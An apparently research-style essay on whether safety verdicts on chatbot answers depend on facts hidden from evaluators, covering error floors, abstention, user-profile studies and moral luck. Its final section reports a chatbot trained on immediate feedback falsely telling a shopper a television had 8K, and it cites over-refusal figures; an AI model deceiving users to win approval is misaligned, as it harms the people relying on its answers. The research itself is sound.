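The clinic could instead drop the check and ask each user about eating disorders, which would add the user's answer to the evaluator's view rather than shrink W. But people with eating disorders often under-report their symptoms, so a user with bulimia may answer "no" and still be in the same same-view set as a healthy user who answers "no". The question separates the two users only if W excludes false answers.

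Testing can't easily show that W is complete, because a situation missing from the tests may be either impossible or just rare. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives related limits for models whose behaviour depends on hidden conditions that seldom occur in tests.

### The lowest achievable error rate

Under strict soundness, a one-in-a-million exception counts as much as a 50% chance of error. An evaluator that can tolerate some mistakes needs to know how often each situation occurs.

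Let p be the chance that an output is acceptable, given the evaluator's view. If the evaluator approves, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if it withholds, it is wrong with probability p. The best it can do on that view is to choose the smaller of the two. Averaged over all the views it receives, its lowest achievable error rate is:

least error = E[min(p, 1 − p)]

E is the average over views, weighted by how often each occurs. Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit the formula to the information theorist Thomas Cover in 1968.

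The floor is zero only if p is 0 or 1 for every view, except perhaps for a set of views with total probability zero. This is the supervenience condition with those exceptions allowed. Widening the view can lower the floor but can't raise it, because an evaluator can always ignore the extra facts.

### A thousand identical exchanges

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same question about a herbal remedy and get the same answer, which is safe for 970 of them and harmful to the other 30.

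An evaluator that reads only the transcript gets the same input for all 1,000 exchanges. It is wrong 30 times if it approves and 970 times if it withholds approval, so no evaluator with this view can have an error rate below 3%.

Now suppose the evaluator also learns whether each user takes a certain medicine. Forty of them do, and 28 of those 40 are harmed.

| User | Exchanges | Safe | Harmful | Chance of being safe |
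|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the medicine | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Does not take it | 960 | 958 | 2 | 99.8% |
| All users | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 97% |

The evaluator makes the fewest errors if it withholds the answer from the 40 users who take the medicine and approves it for the other 960. It is then wrong about 12 users in the first group and 2 in the second, so the lowest possible error rate falls from 3% to 1.4%.

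Counting errors this way gives a harmed user the same weight as a user who misses a good answer. Suppose instead that each approved harm carries a loss of 50 and each withheld safe answer a loss of 1. For an evaluator who sees only the transcript, approving everything gives a total loss of 30 × 50 = 1,500, while withholding everything gives 970. Withholding everything now minimizes the loss, although approving everything produces the fewest errors.

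When the evaluator knows whether each user takes the medicine, withholding the answer from the 40 who do adds a loss of 12, and approving it for the other 960 adds 2 × 50 = 100. The lowest total loss falls from 970 to 112, a much larger improvement than the fall in the error rate. Most of the improvement comes from the 958 people who now get a safe answer that the evaluator would otherwise have withheld.

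With these weights, the evaluator should approve when the chance of harm is below 1 in 51. Given only the transcript, the chance is 3 in 100, which is too high. Among users who don't take the medicine, it is 1 in 480, which is low enough to approve. If a harm were more than 479 times as bad as withholding an answer, the evaluator should withhold the answer from these users too.

A strictly sound evaluator has to withhold the answer from the 960, however many safe answers that loses, because it would harm 2 of them. The answer also harms people in the other group, so the evaluator approves nothing and loses all 970 safe answers, with or without information about the medicine. To approve any of the safe answers, it would need another fact, perhaps an allergy, that separates the 2 from at least some of the 958 whom the answer doesn't harm.

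Even if none of the 960 had been harmed, that wouldn't have proved the group uniformly acceptable, because zero harms in 960 independent cases is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 1 in 320. These calculations also assume that the rates stay fixed, which may not hold if a system learns to exploit the evaluator.

### Estimating the floor from raters

In real cases the evaluator doesn't have a table like this one. Researchers often estimate p by asking many people about the same item and taking the share who say yes. That estimate can make the floor too high or too low.

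Ushio and colleagues describe a case in which the estimated floor on the error rate was too high. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs. Its makers found them by searching for the name of each class, then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, researchers asked around 50 people to identify each small picture. The floor calculated from those answers was higher than the error rate of a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, which would be impossible if the floor were correct. Ushio and colleagues explain that people were less certain because they labelled the pictures after the shrinking. But the classifier also worked from the small pictures, so the pixels must still have contained at least some of the information that people missed.

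Disagreement among raters may likewise reflect limited skill rather than missing facts. Underestimating the floor seems more dangerous for safety work. If 50 raters all call the herbal-remedy transcript safe because they all lack the same fact, the estimated floor is 0%, while the real one is 3%. To estimate p properly, someone has to find out what happened to a sample of users, or at least which of them took the medicine.

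Calibrated probabilities don't solve the problem. An evaluator is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives a 97% chance of being safe, 97% are safe. Ushio and colleagues point out that someone who gives every case the overall average is perfectly calibrated. In the example, an evaluator could know who takes the medicine, ignore it, and say "97% safe" all 1,000 times. Anyone who calculated the floor from these probabilities would get 3%, even though the evaluator could achieve 1.4% with the information it has.

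### Answering "cannot tell"

So far the evaluator has had only two options, so it withholds approval both from answers it knows are harmful and from answers it can't judge. If it can also say "cannot tell", it can avoid every wrong judgment, whatever its view. It approves if every situation in the same-view set is acceptable, rejects if none is, and says "cannot tell" if the set is mixed.

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan (1988) studied programs of this kind in machine learning. They call a learning method reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only for positive cases and "no" only for negative ones. A program that always outputs "I don't know" passes this test, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning it outputs "I don't know" very rarely.

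Their program learns a complicated idea one piece at a time. At each stage it keeps every formula that fits the examples so far, and it answers only when all of those formulas give the same answer. In one example, the program learns who counts as a dependent for US income tax. If it is given a taxpayer who supports an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter after all the generations in between have died, and it has had no similar example, it should return "I don't know."

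El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how much a program can answer without ever being wrong. They measure its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its risk (its error rate on those cases). They show that a program has zero risk if it answers only when all the candidate rules consistent with its training examples agree, and that no other zero-risk method has greater coverage. If there are finitely many candidate rules, the share of unanswered cases shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, there may be no such guarantee. For classifiers that separate cases with a straight line or a flat plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases for which any zero-risk program must answer nothing.

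These programs follow the same unanimity rule as the most permissive sound evaluator, but they are uncertain for a different reason. Rivest and Sloan, like El-Yaniv and Wiener, assume that the input determines the correct answer and that the program hasn't yet learned the rule connecting them, so more examples help. In the fasting case the input doesn't determine the answer, so only a wider view would help. An evaluator that studied more transcripts would still have to say "cannot tell". An evaluator that abstains should, if it can, say whether it failed to understand the case or lacked a fact about it.

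Never being wrong usually means abstaining too often, so most practical systems abstain only when they are unsure enough. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong judgment costs 1 and "cannot tell" costs c, which is less than one half. Chow's rule, in the form given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), is then:

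- approve if p > 1 − c
- say "cannot tell" if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- reject if p < c

The evaluator only needs to know which of the three ranges p falls in. If c is 0.2, the evaluator approves whenever p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

Let c be 0.02 in the herbal-remedy example. With the transcript alone, p is 0.97, so the evaluator returns "cannot tell" all 1,000 times. If it can also see whether each user takes the medicine, it approves the answer for the 960 who don't and returns "cannot tell" for the other 40. Its coverage is 96%, and its risk is 2 in 960, or about 0.2%. That risk doesn't count the 12 users who didn't get the answer even though it was safe for them. Reports of an error rate for an evaluator that can abstain therefore need to include its coverage.

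The value of a "cannot tell" verdict depends on what happens next. If the chatbot stays silent, a good answer is lost just as if the evaluator had rejected it. Suppose instead that a nurse can settle any case at a loss of 0.2, on the earlier scale where a withheld safe answer counts as 1 and an approved harm counts as 50. An evaluator that reads only the transcript should send every case to the nurse, which cuts the total loss from 970 to 200. An evaluator that is also told which users take the medicine should send only those 40, which cuts the loss from 112 to 108. So abstaining helps more when the evaluator's view is poor, but it also takes more of the nurse's time, with 1,000 referrals instead of 40.

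### A definition of "safe" that covers missing information

Another way to deal with missing facts is to change what "safe" means. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) does this for a guardrail, a model that checks the answers of medical AI systems. The guardrail receives an answer r, the available context c, and a scope s that fixes the criteria to apply. The context may include the question, the patient's history, test results and medical evidence. The correct label is:

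- Safe, if c supports the claim that r is safe under s
- Unsafe, otherwise

The guardrail has only two labels, and an answer counts as unsafe if it breaks a rule or if missing or conflicting information "leaves a material safety concern unresolved". The guardrail also gives a reason, which should show whether it found a violation or lacked information. The application using the guardrail then decides whether to accept the answer, ask for a revision or refer it to a person.

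This definition makes the verdict depend only on the answer, the context and the scope, all of which the guardrail receives. The verdict therefore supervenes on the view, and a sound and complete evaluator is possible in principle. If a chatbot gives the fasting answer and the context contains no information about either user's health, the two users are no longer twin cases. If possible bulimia counts as a material concern, the answer is unsafe for both.

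But soundness under this standard guarantees only that the evaluator never approves an answer the context fails to support. The evaluator may still approve an answer that harms someone, for instance if the patient's record wrongly rules out bulimia.

An answer can be labeled "unsafe" even if its advice is sound. In one of the report's examples, an answer recommends statins to a patient with an LDL cholesterol level of 195 mg/dL, citing a guideline that excludes patients above 190. The report labels the answer unsafe because the guideline doesn't apply to this patient, but notes that statins may still be the right treatment.

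The definition depends heavily on what counts as "material". If every conceivable danger did, no answer would be safe, for the same reason that an unlimited W leaves nothing to approve. Someone has to decide which missing facts matter enough to block an answer, because the definition alone doesn't settle that.

In the herbal-remedy example, suppose a possible interaction with the medicine counts as material. When the guardrail has only the transcript, all 1,000 answers are unsafe by definition, including the 970 that would have done no harm. If the application blocks unsafe answers and does nothing else, those 970 users get no answer. Adding data on who takes the medicine leaves a 1-in-480 risk for everyone else. If that risk also counts as material, the application withholds 958 good answers from that group; otherwise, 2 people in the group are harmed.

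The usual test scores won't show how many good answers a guardrail withholds. The largest LingSante MedGuard model has an average F1 score of 87.4% across the 11 parts of the team's own benchmark. But under the definition, flagging a harmless answer because a material fact is missing counts as a correct detection. A guardrail could therefore flag all 1,000 herbal-remedy answers and score perfectly while withholding 970 good ones.

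## When the verdict depends on who the user is

The figures in the herbal-remedy example were invented, but several research groups have measured how much real judgments depend on the user. They have a judge, usually another language model, score a chatbot's answer from the text alone and then again with facts about the user added. A change in the score doesn't by itself prove that the correct verdict has changed, because the judge may be wrong either time.

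### The same answer for nine users

Kempermann and colleagues came closest to building twin cases on purpose. They collected Reddit posts that asked for advice about health or money, used a language model to turn them into general questions, and kept six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt and diet. None of the questions describes the person asking. One question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan.

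For each theme, people who reported working in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The researchers kept three profiles at each level. Each profile covers 14 facts, including age, income, debt, family and health. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. OpenAI's o3 then scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the users in the profiles. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

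| What the judge saw | Health answers | Finance answers |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

For the most vulnerable users, then, the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

One profile describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the weight-loss question recommends eating less than the body burns, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. Kempermann and colleagues point out that this kind of tracking can trigger a relapse. The answer does tell people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions.

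Their other case is less convincing. A single father earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues call this damaging because his cards charge over 20% and savings earn about 4%. At those rates the delay costs him roughly $47 a month, and the answer's next step is to pay off his cards. They also worry that terms such as "CD ladders" could overwhelm him, which is plausible but harder to check.

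In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question so that the models could adapt their answers. They ranked the facts by how relevant professionals thought they were and, separately, by how likely regular chatbot users said they would be to mention them. The two rankings gave similar results, perhaps because their top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health themes and 3.75 for finance.

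The professionals did not always agree about which facts mattered. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. Someone who wants to give an evaluator more facts about the user may therefore struggle to find out which ones to add.

With five facts in the prompt, scores for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. Scores with and without the full profile still differed by about one point, and Kempermann and colleagues conclude that evaluators need profiles even when users disclose a realistic amount about themselves.

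### Donated chat histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied real users instead of imagined ones. They used a crowdwork platform to recruit 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their ChatGPT histories. The histories contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 are about health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored each reply on the scale from Kempermann and colleagues, with the previous five turns as context. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. When given no profile, the judge rated 20.6% of health conversations high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan.

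A second model built the profiles by extracting lasting facts about each user's illnesses, habits, family and state of mind from their earlier conversations. Only 5,657 of the health conversations, from 427 users, came after the user had disclosed such a fact. These conversations were riskier to begin with, with the judge rating 29.3% of them high-risk even without the profile. With the profile, it rated 44.9% high-risk, and the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points within each country.

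The published percentages imply that, without the profile, the judge cleared about 4,000 of these conversations and flagged about 1,660. With it, the judge rated about 1,030 of the cleared conversations high-risk, the one in four that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella emphasise, and cleared about 150 of the flagged ones. Random variation in the judge's scores should move similar numbers of conversations across the line in each direction, but here the ratio is about seven to one. If every rating with the profile were correct, the ratings without it would be wrong for about 21% of the conversations, so the error floor for judging without the profile would be at most 21%.

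Two of the reclassified conversations show what the profile can add. A user in India asked about toning muscle, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises. The judge first scored this 6, then lowered the score to 1 when given the profile, which showed that the user had once had surgery on the small intestine. Heavy lifting could therefore cause a hernia. A user in Brazil got advice on becoming closer to a relative. The score for that advice fell from 7 to 1 because the user had described, in an earlier conversation, being abused by the same relative as a child. Anyone who saw only the later conversation would probably misjudge this case.

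The profile mattered most for questions that don't look medical. Without it, across all the health conversations, those about managing a known condition were most often high-risk (40–48%, depending on the country), followed by those about symptoms (33–40%). The share for general health information was 8–12%. Adding the profile raised the high-risk share for fitness and lifestyle by 26 to 30 points, to between 55% and 68%. The share rose by 14 to 24 points for emotional wellbeing and by 6 to 16 points for clinical questions.

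A likely reason is that people who ask how to manage their diabetes have to mention the diabetes, while people who ask about squats have no obvious reason to mention an old operation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe fitness as among the safest-looking topics before the profile is added. That seems slightly overstated for the users with profiles, since the judge already rated 28–38% of their fitness conversations high-risk, about the same as their health conversations overall.

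### Would any profile have lowered the score?

In both studies, when the judge received the user's profile, its instructions also changed. Two extra rules let it add a point for users with strong resources and subtract one for users with several constraints. Kempermann and colleagues also changed the examples on the scales. Generic advice that ignores a user's constraints became an example of a moderate likelihood of harm. Every answer in their first experiment was generic, because the models knew nothing about the user.

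The one-point rule could explain about half of the 1.8 to 2.2 point drop for highly vulnerable users, but it can't directly explain all of it. The medium-vulnerability profiles give a cleaner comparison, since neither rule was written for them. With those profiles, health answers lost 0.5 to 1.0 points and finance answers lost 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests the effect is real for health advice and much less certain for finance.

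The same rule also makes the second experiment harder to interpret. After five disclosures, the remaining gap for highly vulnerable users was 0.7 to 0.9 points in finance and 1.3 to 1.4 in health. The rule alone could produce the whole finance gap. Any part of the health gap that the rule doesn't explain could come from the nine facts still missing from the prompt, or from models handling the five disclosed facts badly. It would show that the transcript was insufficient only if the missing facts caused it.

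Low-vulnerability profiles raised the scores, so the instructions did not make the judge stricter with every profile. But the judge may still mark down any answer to someone who is poor, ill or lonely, even if those troubles have no bearing on the question. One way to test this is to have the judge score the weight-loss answer for a user whose only difficulty is irrelevant, such as a hearing problem. If the score still fell by a point, the danger of dieting could not explain the drop. Neither study ran such a test.

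Roy Chowdhury and Garimella discuss whether the new instructions caused the drop. Their judge scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the safeguards, using the same scales with and without the profile. All three scores moved towards greater risk in all four countries, and likelihood moved most. They take this as evidence that the judge reassessed the answers rather than merely reacting to the prompt. But the judge scored all three after the same review of the user's circumstances, and most of the questions in that review are about added risks, barriers and constraints. A judge that had simply become stricter would probably have shifted all three scores the same way.

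Their breakdown by topic is better evidence. Conversations about fitness or emotional wellbeing had more than three times the odds of becoming high-risk compared with conversations about general health information, after controlling for the first score, country, age and gender. A uniformly stricter judge probably wouldn't produce such a difference. Also, 12–14% of conversations scored higher with the profile, while 34–41% scored lower. It would be easy to test this directly with the donated data by giving the judge each conversation with another user's profile.

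### A lower score is not an injury

Neither study followed users to find out what happened, so nobody knows whether the person in India lifted the weights or whether the surgery was recent enough to matter. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state that they observed risk scores and no health outcomes, so "one in four" is the share of cleared conversations that a model reclassified, not the share of users who came to harm.

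The reclassifications also lack a human check. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare their judge with doctors or financial advisers, which they call a fundamental limitation. They also used only three profiles for each level and theme, too few to represent the people who ask such questions. In the donated data, one of the two researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, most often harmful advice or a failure to refer the user to a professional. But the judge had flagged these conversations without a profile, so the check doesn't cover the ones that changed category when a profile was added.

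The profile may also describe the wrong person. Only 46% to 64% of the health conversations concerned the user's own health. Some of the others concerned a child or another dependent, and a mother's stomach ulcer is barely relevant to treating her son's fever. Profiles can go out of date because they accumulate facts across conversations, and a user who mentioned smoking in 2023 may have since quit.

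### When the model knows who is asking

In the first experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the judge knew about the user and the model did not. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the user's profile to the model. It calls a response "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group. Its benchmark pairs each of 1,507 requests with a profile that makes the request dangerous, such as a pregnant user who wants to buy alcohol. Another 429 pairs match requests from the same collection with a harmless profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record.

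A model counted as safe if it refused a dangerous request, and as helpful if it fulfilled a harmless one. On average, the 18 models refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%.

The result looks worse because the models also refused 18.4% of the harmless requests on average, almost the same share as for the dangerous ones. GPT-4o-mini refused 7.4% of the dangerous requests and 8.2% of the harmless ones, so the profile seems to have made hardly any difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did respond to the profile, refusing 63.8% of the dangerous requests and 30.5% of the harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in size and probably in their mix of topics. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

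The prompt always contained the deciding fact, so these failures show a lack of skill rather than a lack of information. Some models did better when In and colleagues had them first list what to avoid for the given user and then answer with the list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals of dangerous requests rose to 83.5% with no loss of helpfulness, but the average for the 15 general-purpose models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

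Refusal is a crude measure of safety, though. In one of the benchmark's examples, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. In another, a convicted arsonist asks for the best way to start a fire quickly. Many people would object to a shop assistant who refused to serve people with depression, and the arsonist may be going camping. Even with the profile, the same-view set contains both a camper and someone planning a crime, so a wider view has not removed the problem.

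### Which of two answers is better

In many evaluations, the judge picks the better of two answers rather than deciding whether one answer is safe. Here, too, the right choice can depend on the user. For example, a cheerful account of the benefits of coffee may suit most people who ask whether coffee is good for them, but not someone with high blood pressure.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 questions from five widely used chatbot test sets. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For these, the researchers generated follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." They then compared three pairs of chatbots by having people and language models choose the better answer.

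The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each chatbot in a pair won, with ties making up the rest. The chatbots never saw the context, so their answers are the same throughout, and only what the evaluators see changes.

| Pair | People, no context | People, with context | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.2 / 48.8 | 40.9 / 50.5 | 39.1 / 53.0 | 53.7 / 46.0 |
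| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 58.8 / 37.5 | 45.9 / 36.5 | 47.4 / 47.1 | 44.9 / 54.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 38.8 / 54.1 | 36.7 / 50.0 | 55.2 / 39.2 | 46.7 / 52.9 |

The model judges changed their favourite in all three pairs, although Claude's initial lead was only 0.3 points, while people kept the same favourite in each pair. People judged only 100 questions per pair, so the comparison could have missed a modest change. Still, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the safety studies, which relied on model judges. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check each item of context explicitly and so magnify small differences between answers.

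People did change their minds when the chatbots were also given the context and could adapt to it. They then preferred GPT-4o to Gemini 1.5 Flash by 52.8% to 33.0%, and Gemma to Jamba by 49.4% to 34.5%.

Context also raised agreement among the model judges by about 3 to 11 points. Higher agreement is useful, but it doesn't prove the judges are right, since they could all give too much weight to the same detail.

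An answer written without context still suits some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of user. Gemini rated the answers as more relevant to people in Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings agreed moderately with Gemini's on age and culture but only weakly on income. Kempermann and colleagues suspect that a judge without a user profile similarly scores every answer for an average user.

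### Safe for this user, or reasonable given what the user said

These experiments mix two questions that also arose for the two fasters: whether the answer was good for this user, and whether the model answered well given what it could know.

Kempermann and colleagues asked only the first question. They told the judge that only the judge, and not the AI, knew the user's background. A score of 2 for the girl recovering from anorexia therefore means that the answer endangers her, not necessarily that the model did anything wrong. The model had no way to know that she was 17 or had been ill. But some people who ask about losing weight will have had an eating disorder, and the model could have put its warning first and still given an answer almost as useful to everyone else. Someone who knew nothing about her could reasonably fault the answer for not putting the warning first.

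An answer can also be careless without harming the user. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes blood thinners, and it recommends aspirin for his headache without mentioning the risk of bleeding. In fact, his doctor stopped the blood thinners last month. The aspirin does him no harm, but the answer was careless given what he had said.

The transcript is often all the information the model has about the user, but it may not be enough to judge whether the model answered well, because that also depends on who tends to ask the question. If half the people who asked about fasting had bulimia, a good answer would open with a warning. That proportion is the same for every copy of the conversation on a given service, so an evaluator can look it up once without investigating each user.

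Memory features make the second question harder, because a chatbot can carry over facts from earlier conversations that an evaluator who reads only the latest one may not see. Suppose two users who have both had intestinal surgery ask the same question about toning muscle and get the same answer, but only one user's chatbot has a stored note about the surgery. The answer is equally dangerous for both users, but only the chatbot with the note had the information it needed to warn its user. These are twin cases for the second question even though the users are alike.

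Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that in most of the harmful cases they examined, the information needed to avoid the harm was already in the user's history. They conclude that ChatGPT personalised its tone and content but not its safety behaviour. This criticism is fair if the model had access to the earlier conversations, but they do not report which conversations ran with memory switched on. Without memory, the model had no access to details from earlier conversations, such as an old operation.

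The facts a model could know may also include those it could have learned by asking. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a system they built to ask users for background before answering improved safety scores by up to 31.6%, with an average of 2.7 questions. If two or three questions are enough to reveal a serious danger, the user's failure to mention it is a weaker excuse for a model that asked none.

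## When the verdict depends on what happens afterwards

A user's bulimia or old operation is already a fact when the chatbot replies, so somebody could have found it out. The consequences of the reply haven't happened yet. If a healthy user follows the fasting plan and faints on a staircase two weeks later, a record made on the day of the reply can't include the fall, even if it covers the user's whole medical history.

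Let h(x, w) be everything that has happened in world w up to the moment when output x appears. If verdicts supervened on the past and present, this would be true:

∀w₁, w₂ ∀x ∈ w₁ ∀y ∈ w₂: h(x, w₁) = h(y, w₂) → V(x, w₁) = V(y, w₂)

Under a standard that counts results, the claim fails if two worlds can share a past and then diverge, for example because someone's foot slips by chance in only one of them. Without chance, the complete state of the present would determine the future and the claim would hold, but an evaluator would have to know that complete state and be able to calculate the future from it. In practice, this leaves a minimum error rate that even all the information available on the day can't reduce.

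Sometimes an evaluator can wait for the outcome. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it can't.

### A cure, a poison and a partial remedy

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether results should affect the verdict on an act at all. They have defended three standards:

- *Actual-result*: an act is right if no alternative would in fact have turned out better.
- *Evidence-based*: an act is right if no alternative had a higher expected value, given the agent's evidence. The expected value is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together.
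- *Belief-based*: an act is right if no alternative had a higher expected value by the agent's own beliefs, however poor the reasons for them.

Tanyi and Andrić (2016) call the actual-result view objective consequentialism and point out that, on this view, risk doesn't affect whether an act is right. They define subjective consequentialism by expected value, a definition that leaves open whether the probabilities come from the evidence or from the agent's beliefs.

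The best-known test case comes from Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A will certainly relieve his illness without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Almost everyone thinks Jill should prescribe A. But by the actual-result standard A is certain to be wrong, because either B or C would have cured John. The evidence-based standard avoids this by comparing expected values. If a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 80 and death −1,000, drug A has an expected value of 80, while drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450.

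Jill can't solve the problem by choosing the drug most likely to be the best. B has a 50% chance of being the best and A has none, but her choice should depend on how bad the mistake would be, as with the herbal remedy.

The table adds a careless doctor who has misread the trials and feels sure that B is the cure.

| Prescription | Actual-result | Evidence-based | Belief-based |
|---|---|---|---|
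| Jill prescribes A | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Jill gambles on B, which is the cure | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The careless doctor prescribes B, which is the poison | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The verdict has a different base under each standard. Under the evidence-based standard, the base is Jill's options, her evidence and the values of the possible results. The belief-based standard replaces her evidence with her beliefs. Under the actual-result standard, the base has to include what all three drugs would have done to John. Waiting won't reveal all of these facts, because if Jill prescribes A, John's later medical record will show partial relief but not what B would have done.

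A chatbot could be in Jill's place. In two possible worlds, it reads the same trial reports and recommends B in the same words, but B is the cure in one world and the poison in the other. By the actual-result standard, these are twin cases. By the evidence-based standard, both recommendations are wrong for the same reason, and an evaluator that can see the chatbot's evidence can reach that verdict immediately. If all that evidence is in the transcript or in published medical knowledge, the evaluator needs no further facts about John.

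The evidence-based standard removes the need to know the future, but it may still be hard to apply. Utilitarians often turn to expected value when critics object that nobody can know all the consequences of an act. The philosopher Fred Feldman discusses Jackson's case and argues that turning to expected value does not adequately answer the objection that utilitarianism is impractical. Jill has three options with known odds, whereas a chatbot that answers a question about debt could give thousands of different answers, each with many possible results whose probabilities nobody has measured. An evaluator that struggles with this lacks skill or time, which better tools might supply, but no tool would let it know what will happen next month.

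### Two drivers with bad brakes

People don't consistently judge by the evidence, though. Nagel (1976) discusses negligence in *Moral luck*, and the usual example is two otherwise conscientious drivers who both forgot to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most of us blame that driver far more, although both took the same risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as occurring when someone is correctly judged for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. This conflicts with the principle that people deserve moral judgment only for what they control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to sound like a contradiction. His example is a partly fictional Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thinks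 whether the choice can be justified depends on how the paintings turn out.

Adam Smith had already suggested avoiding the problem of luck by judging only intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this tempting but notes that luck affects intentions as well. Luck also affects evidence, since a chatbot's reason to warn a user may depend on whether the user happens to mention a heart condition. An evidence-based verdict therefore removes luck in how things turn out, which Nagel calls resultant luck, but doesn't remove luck in what evidence the chatbot has.

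An injury can be part of what makes the verdict on an AI output negative, as the actual-result standard requires, or it can be evidence that the answer was bad when it was given. A garage that learns of the accident has a reason to check the brakes of both cars, and a developer who hears that one user fainted should likewise re-examine the fasting answer for everyone who got it, including those who came to no harm. But someone deciding whether to compensate a user needs to know whether that user fainted.

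### Rating a chatbot before and after the purchase

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The raters usually respond straight after the conversation, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making the outcome look good, because what it says influences their guesses.

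One test of the idea used shopping advice. A customer sees three televisions, A, B and C, and needs one with 8K resolution. The chatbot can read a table of prices and eight features for each set, but the customer has to ask the chatbot for this information. In one example, A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K, while B ($1,010) has no resolution listed. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

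Liang and colleagues measured the customer's real benefit, which they call true utility, as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

The proposed alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing it. With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator gets limited information, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement, while with *oracle hindsight* it gets all the information.

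The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B under two training methods, PPO and DPO. PPO trains a separate model to predict the evaluator's preferences, then uses it to score new answers. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

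| Training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

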